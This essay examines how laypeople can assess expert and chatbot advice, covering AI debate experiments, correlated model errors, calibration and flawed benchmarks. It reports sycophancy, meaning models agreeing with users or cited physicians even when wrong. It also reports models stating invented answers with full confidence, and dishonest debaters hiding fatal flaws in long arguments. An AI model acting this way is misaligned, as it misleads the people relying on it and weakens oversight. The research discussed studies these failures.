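Bob's task is much harder if he knows that Alice's total is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Suppose he has looked up the number of primes up to 100 but cannot count the primes in any smaller range. He must guess which half to challenge each time, and his chance of guessing right six times in a row is 1 in 64.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. To do this, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. The debater soon has several false claims to build on, each of which sounded reasonable when it was introduced.

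The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. An argument that needs fifty independent steps, each 98% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of being right. But a judge who checks one step will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is sound, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart. In one sound argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the most the two sides disagreed about any single step was roughly 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

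They also point out that experts know many things they could not demonstrate to a layperson step by step. A pharmacist who has dealt with hundreds of warfarin patients may rightly sense that a plan is risky and still lose the argument about it.

One solution is to make the debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so that an honest opponent can find any flaw with reasonable effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed this idea in 2023 as "doubly-efficient debate". But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written version may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

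*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier task. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how probable each of them is. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. An estimator that suspects a flaw doesn't have to find it. It can give several claims low probabilities, and it wins if the prover cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power.

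However, the method also rejects some correct arguments. It accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. The fifty-step argument is unstable, because lowering the probability of each step from 99% to 98% lowers that of the conclusion from 61% to 36%. An argument that a program works might be stable if it relied on many overlapping tests, so that no single test mattered much. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error.

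### How well people judge debates

Experiments with people have mostly tested the simpler question of whether judges choose the right answer more often after a debate. Many compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned and the judge decides whether to accept it.

In the early experiments, debaters could usually read a text that the judges could not read in full. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not make these judges more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from the text and answer the judge's questions, and debate worked better than consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between AI systems also helped judges who could not see the text. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found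 that debate did not consistently help AI judges on questions with no hidden text. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the quotations, which gave judges genuine evidence they could not otherwise see.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In each session, participants gave an initial answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The AI systems could cite reference sources, and participants could ask them questions.

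Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. People with mainstream views were right 15.2 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. Both formats helped sceptics, so the gap for them was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Consultancy did badly here partly because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The detailed results imply that people chose the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in only 37% when it was wrong. If they responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than they did after a debate. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. On these figures, a novice with one very reliable chatbot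 might do worse by staging a debate, but can't be sure of this without knowing how reliable the chatbot is.

Debate also improved calibration, the match between people's confidence and how often they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so people's stated probabilities were only slightly better than that after debates, and worse after consultancies.

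### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In its five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In debates, a separate copy of the model defended each statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The arguments did not rely on any text hidden from the participants.

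Three of the experiments tested people judging alone. In one, participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic.

| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the rise in the first row is too large to attribute to chance. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it.

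The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing because about half of its members held a false belief about the general topic. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to fit that belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft tends to choose the wrong statement about US policy on supersonic flights. Of the 45 people with a false general belief, 20.0% chose the right statement before the debate and 44.4% did afterwards. Among the other 47, the share rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

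Most of the improvement therefore came from people who had started far below chance. The consultancy group also included people with false general beliefs, but 37.5% of them were right at the start. Some of the low scorers in the debate group may just have guessed badly the first time and might have improved on a second try without any debate.

An accuracy of 57.6% on a choice between two statements is far from dependable. A person with that accuracy would misjudge about 42 of 100 disputes, compared with 50 for someone tossing a coin. In a group of 92, coin tosses would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The nine-point difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. After the debate, participants' average confidence was 68%, about ten points higher than their accuracy. Consultancy raised average confidence from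 57% to 73% without improving accuracy.

High confidence was still a useful sign that a reader was right. Among people who read a debate in this experiment or in the two experiments that added a discussion after the debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75.0% of the time. Only 27.6% of these readers were that confident.

In the discussion experiments, accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it among the 127 people who then talked to each other, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 who then talked to two AI systems. Each rise could be due to chance, and the discussions added almost nothing. Carro and colleagues also sorted participants into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8%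 and 65.3%.

A novice could let another AI system judge the debate, but AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges told to adopt the background and beliefs of particular people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

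Neither study tests the 2018 proposal fully. The researchers assigned the debaters their answers and did not train them through debate, so the debaters had no chance to learn that honesty wins. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having specialists in each field check them.

They also told participants not to look anything up. In one debate, about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, one side said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Anyone with an encyclopedia could have settled this disagreement in a minute, but participants had to rely on how convincing each side sounded. The 57.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do if they used a debate to find out which facts to check.

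The patient can look things up. Suppose the pharmacist objects that the chatbot's plan won't work because her clinic can't check her INR for another ten days. She can ring the clinic. If it confirms the delay, she has a good reason to reject the plan without knowing any pharmacology. If it can see her in three days, her advisers are back to arguing about which choice is less risky, which depends on many imperfect studies. Irving and colleagues recognised that refuting one point settles little when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, but the patient would then have to judge whether that confidence was justified.

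## Agreement, credentials and interests

The patient's advisers disagree about what she should do, but both say that co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect. If a second chatbot made the same claim, three sources would agree. Whether that should make her more confident depends on how each source arrived at the claim.

### Counting heads

When experts disagree, counting each view's supporters can mislead a novice. Goldman gives two examples. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Likewise, a rumour heard from four people is no more credible than a rumour heard from one if all four merely repeated it.

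He proves the point with likelihood ratios. If two sources, X and Y, both assert a claim H, the likelihood ratio for the pair is R₁ × R₂, where

R₁ = P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)

R₂ = P(Y asserts H, given that X does, if H is true) / P(Y asserts H, given that X does, if H is false)

R₁ is X's own likelihood ratio. R₂ is the probability that Y agrees with X when X is right, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when X is wrong. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so R₂ is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. R₂ is also 1 if Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether or not X is right. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree with X in either case a "non-discriminating reflector".

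Suppose the patient thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and X, whose likelihood ratio is 4, asserts it. Her odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. What she should think after hearing Y depends on what kind of source Y is.

| Y is | Agrees with X if H is true | Agrees with X if H is false | R₂ | Her confidence if Y agrees | Her confidence if Y disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
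| conditionally independent of X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% | 50% |
| partly dependent on X | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% | 50% |
| a mere follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% | (never happens) |

Two sources are conditionally independent if, given the truth, what one says makes no difference to what the other is likely to say. With these figures, the partly dependent source provides much weaker evidence than the independent one when it agrees, but equally strong evidence when it disagrees.

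To count Y's agreement as extra evidence, the patient needs some reason to think Y might have noticed if X were wrong. Goldman describes two ways Y could have noticed. Y may have reached the claim without relying on X, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, thought of objections X had missed, and found answers to them.

The smaller side can therefore have the better evidence. If a guru and a hundred followers assert a claim that two independent critics deny, and the guru and each critic have a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds are 16 to 4 in the critics' favour. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who would not deserve more credence than evolutionary scientists just because they outnumbered them, at least from a novice who knew roughly how each group forms its beliefs.

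The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could treat experts as independent unless they had reason not to. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third parties.

### Whether chatbots make the same mistakes

The same worry applies to chatbots, which may have learned from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Across 349 models and a harder set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Some wrong options are probably just more tempting than others, but a user who relies on agreement is misled whatever the reason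 for the shared error.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A user who compared their answers would rarely have noticed a mistake that both models made.

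Recent models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. On one set of 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the models always err together. Among six leading models, those from different companies had about as many errors in common as three from Google did.

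If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they will be right in about 95% of the cases where they agree. If their errors were independent, they would be right in more than 99% of those cases. The second judge is still useful because it will disagree with about 40% of the first judge's mistakes. These figures come from comparing responses and may differ for questions of fact.

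Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three models above count as about 1.4 judges. Five small open models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges, count as about 3.5. This number does not measure how often a majority vote will be right. When the researchers combined five small models with six leading ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 judges and its vote was right 91.5% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own reached 93.3%.

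Taking the majority answer from several AI models can help someone who does not know which model is best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. They conclude that voting does not help. But the majority answer was right more often than eleven of the fifteen models, and a user who picked a model at random would have been right only about 75% of the time.

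Models can also agree on an answer that differs from the answer key because the key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models had apparently failed. On seven of these questions, at least 36 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

### Asking the same chatbot again

A user who has only one chatbot can ask it again, perhaps in other words, but this is closer to consulting an expert's follower than a second expert. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A novice may not know which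 set her own question resembles, so she may not be able to tell how far to trust a unanimous answer.

Challenging the answer works a little better. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, showed it to the model and asked again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. If the true rates are about 20% and 5%, the chance that a unanimous MedQA answer is right would rise from 86.6% to only 88.5% when the model keeps it. When the model changes its answer, the chance that the original was right would fall to 61.8%.

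According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the amount of agreement among one model's repeated answers can be a better guide to whether the answer is right than the amount of agreement among different models, even though a group of different models is right more often.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) turns this kind of questioning into a "reliance certificate" for choices between two options where nobody can look up the right answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Software asks the model the question again in four ways, and the certificate depends on where the recommendation first reverses.

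| Test | Example | Category if the recommendation first reverses here |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same words again | No Warrant |
| Reword it without changing the choice | Name the tablet first | No Warrant |
| Make it narrower | Ask about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| Make it broader, or ask about a related case | Ask about high-school students | Basic Warrant |

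A recommendation that never reverses is categorized as "Strong Warrant". Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions and separately gave people the same choices. People tended to agree with each other more on questions where a model's recommendation was in a higher category. The trend was statistically significant for six of the seven models.

But people can also agree with each other and be wrong, and Vardi and Sedoc do not claim their certificate measures truth. A model that had learned the same falsehood about every kind of student could earn Strong Warrant. A model's consistency is evidence of truth only to the extent that its wrong answers are less stable than its right ones. Inconsistency is usually more informative, because a model that gives two incompatible answers to the same question must be wrong at least once.

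An answer that reverses when the question is narrowed can show the patient which facts about herself to mention to the pharmacist, so the reversal may not be a fault.

### Telling a chatbot what an expert thinks

If the patient tells the chatbot what the pharmacist said and asks whether it agrees, its answer may not be an independent second opinion. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave eleven open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, along with a line saying which answer a person of a stated rank endorsed. The models generally chose the endorsed answer more often when that person's rank was higher.

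A small version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 54.3% of MedQA questions correctly without the added line. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points, to 18.7%, when a board-certified physician did. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose to 92.4%.

If a user tells the model the physician's opinion, the model's agreement is almost no evidence that the physician is right. The model agreed with the physician 92.4% of the time when the physician was right and perhaps as much as 81.3% of the time when the physician was wrong, a ratio of 1.14. If she had kept the opinion to herself, the model would have chosen the right answer 54.3% of the time and any particular wrong one about 15% of the time, assuming it spread its mistakes evenly over three options. That ratio is about 3.6. Starting from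 even odds, agreement would raise her confidence in the physician to 53% if she had shared the opinion and to 78% if she hadn't.

The effect varied, and Qwen-2.5-14B even did better on MedQA when a student endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed anything. The models were fairly small, and Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the model's probabilities for the answer letters instead of letting it write out its reasoning. A current chatbot may therefore be harder to sway. But a patient loses nothing by asking the question before mentioning anyone's opinion.

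### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A pharmacy school or licensing body certifies people who have mastered what it considers the basic methods and facts of the field. The patient can look up the pharmacist's licence without knowing any pharmacology, and learn from it that people in the field have examined the pharmacist and were satisfied.

American courts rely on experts' opinions of each other in a similar way. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993 the governing test for scientific testimony was whether the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court then replaced that test with looser criteria, which still include general acceptance, along with peer review.

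Since credentials are a form of agreement, they have the same weakness. Ten pharmacists who learned from one textbook may all repeat its mistakes, and a layperson could not tell this from their licences. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, which cast serious doubt on the expertise of well-credentialed practitioners. It is harder to say whether a novice can tell a sound profession from an unsound one without expertise of her own.

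### Interests

A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman says that if she has no other evidence, she is justified in trusting an expert who has no reason to mislead her more than a rival who does. Interests can also distort an expert's sincere opinions.

He cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

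Suppose that the nonprofit studies are always right, that companies test an equally good mix of drugs, and that company studies never reach an unfavourable conclusion about a good drug. Then 62% of the drugs are good. Since 95% of company studies avoid an unfavourable conclusion, a drug with such a result has about a 65% chance of being good (62 ÷ 95), hardly better than the 62% a reader could have assumed without reading the study. An unfavourable conclusion from a company study would be far more convincing. However, assuming an equally good mix may be unfair to the companies, because they may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

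Interests are harder to detect when a whole field shares them. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seemed, even if none of them had copied another.

### Anderson's procedure

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson combines several of these kinds of evidence in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Her procedure lets laypeople assess scientists without assessing the science. They first ask who has expertise, meaning access to the relevant information and the skill to evaluate it. They then consider whether those experts are honest, or select only the data that suit them and misrepresent their opponents. They also check that the experts are epistemically responsible, for example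 by seeing whether they respond to other people's evidence and objections. Finally, they look for a consensus among the experts who pass these tests.

It makes sense to consider the consensus last, because its value as evidence depends partly on whether the scientists who agree also respond to objections. Those who do are more likely than mere followers to notice when their colleagues are wrong.

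Anderson applies her criteria to the claim that people are causing global warming, and says that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can easily do the same. Some philosophers doubt that it is easy. Anderson acknowledges a gap between the scientific consensus on global warming and public opinion. Many people may never have tried to apply the criteria, so the gap doesn't show that the criteria are hard to use.

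The procedure gives the patient only part of what she needs. The FDA, the HSE and Fischer's research group all warn of the interaction, and none of them sells her the tablets. But they differ on what to do about it, which is what she has to decide.

### What a chatbot has instead

No profession has examined and licensed the patient's chatbot. The nearest equivalent is an evaluation by people who did not build it and do not profit from it, such as the surgeons' ratings of ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers about warfarin. Benchmark scores can also help, but their value depends on who ran the test and what it covered. On the Colombian questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice items right, but no model averaged more than about 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it had to answer in its own words, as chatbots usually do.

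A licence also belongs to one person, while a company can replace the model behind a chatbot's name. Vardi and Sedoc used a different model in a second test of their certificate because the two Llama models from their main test were no longer available to them. An evaluation the patient finds online may describe a model she can no longer use.

A developer makes money if people keep using its chatbot, so a favourable report on its own model deserves some of the caution that a drug company's study of its own drug does. An admission of weakness deserves more weight. OpenAI, for example, said that its model's proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

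Commercial interest can also affect the answers through training. If a developer trains a model to give responses that people prefer, the model may learn to tell them what they want to hear. This tendency is called sycophancy, and Mammen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sharma and others which found that models agree with users even when the users are wrong. Unlike a drug company's interest, which favours the same drug for every reader, sycophancy favours whatever each user already thinks. A patient who writes that she hates bothering her doctor might be told that INR checks will be enough, while one who writes that she is terrified of bleeding might be told that she should ask for another antibiotic.

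Asking a second chatbot may not reveal this if its developer trained it in the same way. The patient could instead ask the first chatbot twice, in separate conversations, once as if she hoped to take the tablets and once as if she hoped to avoid them. If the advice changes to match, she should give it little weight. If it stays the same, it probably isn't just meant to please her, though it could still be wrong.

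## Past accuracy as evidence

The patient could also ask how often each adviser has been right before. Goldman thinks past accuracy may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. It also gives him his strongest reply to the source premise, that telling whether someone is an expert requires that expert's knowledge. The obvious objection is that the novice can't count an expert's right answers without knowing which answers were right, and she has no opinions in the field that she can rely on.

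### Predictions that come true

Goldman answers that a statement is esoteric only from a particular position, and people's positions change. In 2001, most people could only have guessed whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there that day will know. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, other people can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, even if they never learn what it is.

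A layperson can check repairs in the same way. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an air conditioner can still see whether it runs after a technician has worked on it. Medical treatment is harder to check because many patients recover without it, so Goldman asks whether treated patients recover faster than untreated ones. Socrates does not consider this kind of test in the *Charmides*.

A run of right answers might be luck. If a thousand people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, and that person will look like an expert to anyone who hasn't heard about the others. But if each question has a hundred equally likely answers, the chance that any of the thousand guesses three out of three correctly is about 1 in 1,000.

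Goldman's examples have far more possible answers than that. A doctor picks one medicine from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon chose from countless possible procedures. However, only answers that a non-expert might seriously consider should count. A doctor who recommends paracetamol for a headache also picks one medicine from tens of thousands, but almost anyone could make the same choice.

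Once a novice has confirmed that a few people are experts, she can extend some trust to people they have trained or vouch for. Suppose the patient's clinic has changed her warfarin dose many times and has usually predicted her INR a week later correctly. She has good evidence that the clinic understands warfarin, and some reason to trust a pharmacist it recommends. Her trust should weaken with each recommendation in the chain. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 73% chance that three in a row are all sound. Goldman adds that some experts teach better than others or are stricter about whom they certify.

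He also admits that novices will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in front of them. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate two rival witnesses. His eclipse example has a similar drawback, because nobody who read about the eclipse in 2001 is likely to see whether it happens. Those readers have to judge astronomers by predictions they can check sooner.

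### What thirty right answers show

Suppose the patient has checked thirty of the chatbot's answers and found no mistakes. If the chatbot were wrong 10% of the time, the chance of this result would be only 4% (0.9³⁰), so its error rate is probably below 10%. But if it were wrong 5% of the time, the chance would be 21%, so she can't rule out a 5% error rate.

If an expert or AI system gets *n* answers right in a row, a layperson can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than the *p* that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. This limit is about 10% after thirty right answers and 3% after a hundred, and she would need about 300 to bring it down to 1%. A single mistake among thirty answers would raise the limit from 10% to about 15%.

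These figures also hold only if the questions she checked are a fair sample of the ones that matter to her, and they usually aren't. The answers a layperson can check most easily are the widely published ones, which a chatbot is also most likely to get right. If a chatbot is wrong on 1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, it has a 74% chance of getting all thirty right when she checks thirty easy ones, but she would learn nothing from that about its accuracy on hard ones.

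A model can be far more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave fourteen models 259 questions along with documents that contained the answers. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 correctly. That result alone would suggest an error rate of no more than about 1.2%. The researchers also asked 3,000 questions that the models probably or certainly could not answer, about invented people and places, recent events, obscure facts and documents with the key detail removed. GPT-5.4-mini answered 63% of these incorrectly and without any qualification.

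That figure is probably too high. The researchers sorted the responses with software, and when people relabelled a sample, the rate of unqualified wrong answers fell by about 15 percentage points on average across the models. The models also had no access to search, and the questions were chosen for their difficulty, so 63% should not be read as the error rate in everyday use. Still, a user who had tested GPT-5.4-mini only on questions like the 259 would have had no warning of how it behaved on the others.

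In some fields, a novice gets feedback slowly or never. Someone who follows pension advice may wait thirty years to find out whether it was good. If the patient takes a different antibiotic and doesn't bleed, she will never learn whether co-trimoxazole would have harmed her.

Counting other patients' outcomes can mislead her too. If 2% of patients have a serious bleed on one plan and 1% on the other, an adviser who always recommended the worse plan would still see 98% of patients avoid one. Researchers would need about 2,300 patients on each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few pharmacists will follow that many, so a pharmacist may not learn which plan is safer even over a long career.

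### Uneven ability and new versions

A pharmacist who knows a lot about warfarin probably knows a fair amount about other drugs, but chatbots' abilities are less predictable. When Şenol and colleagues tested fourteen models, Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on questions about documents with a missing detail but tenth on questions about invented people and places. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the document questions and first on the ones about invented people and places. Both kinds of question test whether a model admits that it lacks an answer, so a user might easily assume that a model good at one would be good at the other.

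The contrast can be sharper between fields. In June, the research institute Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that its corrected mathematics benchmark showed a significant increase in AI systems' ability. The July issue reported that AI systems seemed to struggle to learn from experience when playing a complex board game. People who do research-level mathematics can usually get better at a board game by playing it.

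A model's past accuracy can also be a poor guide to the accuracy of a new version. Şenol and colleagues compared four older models with their successors, and all four successors scored higher overall. With only four pairs, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all the differences would be in the same direction by luck. A successor can also score higher overall but do worse in some respects. Claude 5 Sonnet gave unqualified wrong answers to 16.0% of the questions, compared with 12.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, although errors by the sorting software could account for a difference that small. Claude 5 Sonnet scored higher overall mainly because its stated confidence was a much better guide to whether it was right.

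### Stated confidence as a record

If a source says how sure it is, the novice can also track its calibration. To measure calibration, researchers group a source's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a chatbot says it is 90% sure of each of sixty answers and gets 42 right, or 70%. It says it is 60% sure of each of forty others and gets 24 right, or 60%. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy is 20 points for the first group and zero for the second, so the average gap across all the answers is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points. A user who knew this could treat "90% sure" as 70% and leave "60% sure" unchanged.

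Şenol and colleagues tested fourteen models in August 2026 and found average gaps ranging from 14 points for Claude 5 Sonnet to 74 points for Gemma 4 31B. They counted only answers given without hedging. Half of the 3,000 questions had no right answer, so any confidence in answering those was misplaced, and the gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

A chatbot that often admits ignorance may still be poorly calibrated when it answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged on 86% of the questions, more than any other model, but its average calibration gap was 42 points. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on 28% and had the second-smallest gap, at 37 points. Its predecessor, GPT-4o mini, had a gap of 70 points, so a user who had learned to discount the old model's confidence would have discounted the new one's too much.

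Even the confidence scores can be hard to interpret. The researchers told the models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they declined to answer. Depending on the model, they followed this instruction between 7% and 80% of the time, and many often reported 100% instead. For some models, the 100% may have expressed confidence that declining was correct.

Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot doesn't help the patient decide which answers to doubt if its confidence never varies, as when it is right 75% of the time and always says it is 75% sure. To judge calibration, she also needs to check enough answers at each level of confidence, and she could learn very little from thirty answers spread over five levels.

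### Benchmarks as public records

Few people will check 300 answers themselves, but they can look up how a model did on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of grading them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in real software, graded by automated tests. A score of 80.9%, the highest when OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. That margin accounts for chance in which tasks were included, but not for bad tasks or bad grading, which a layperson can't judge.

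Specialists have also misjudged the problems used to test AI systems. To make SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined some of the problems that leading systems had failed to solve, and wrote that they were "confident" that between 5% and 10% of the whole set was flawed.

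Eight months later, OpenAI published its audit as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail. The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is seriously flawed.

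OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one task and its solution from the task's ID alone. Flawed tests make scores too low and prior exposure makes them too high, and a novice can't tell which effect is larger.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good repair either. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four people who maintain software in the benchmark to review fixes that had passed. They would not have accepted many of those fixes into the software (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

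OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that one too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some tests were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass.

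Even in mathematics, where problems have definite answers, a benchmark can contain errors. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath consists of hundreds of problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed, almost all of them unpublished. Its designers chose problems with large or complicated answers so that a guess would have less than a 1% chance of being right. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

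The true figure was far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If the official answers to a third of the problems had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 67%.

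New questions reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers, but there are often few of them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* by Howlett (2026) describes a June 2026 test of ten research problems. The best model got six or seven basically right. Even if it got seven, its success rate on problems like these could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, because ten problems is such a small sample.

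### Evaluators who correct their mistakes

Benchmark scores still have some value to a novice, because OpenAI and Epoch AI published the mistakes themselves, and a published correction is evidence of how careful an evaluator is. Suppose 60% of careful evaluators publish a major correction within two years, while only 20% of careless ones do. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a novice who started at even odds should become 75% confident that an evaluator who published one is careful. If an evaluator published none in that time, her confidence should fall to 33%, although a benchmark without errors would need no correction.

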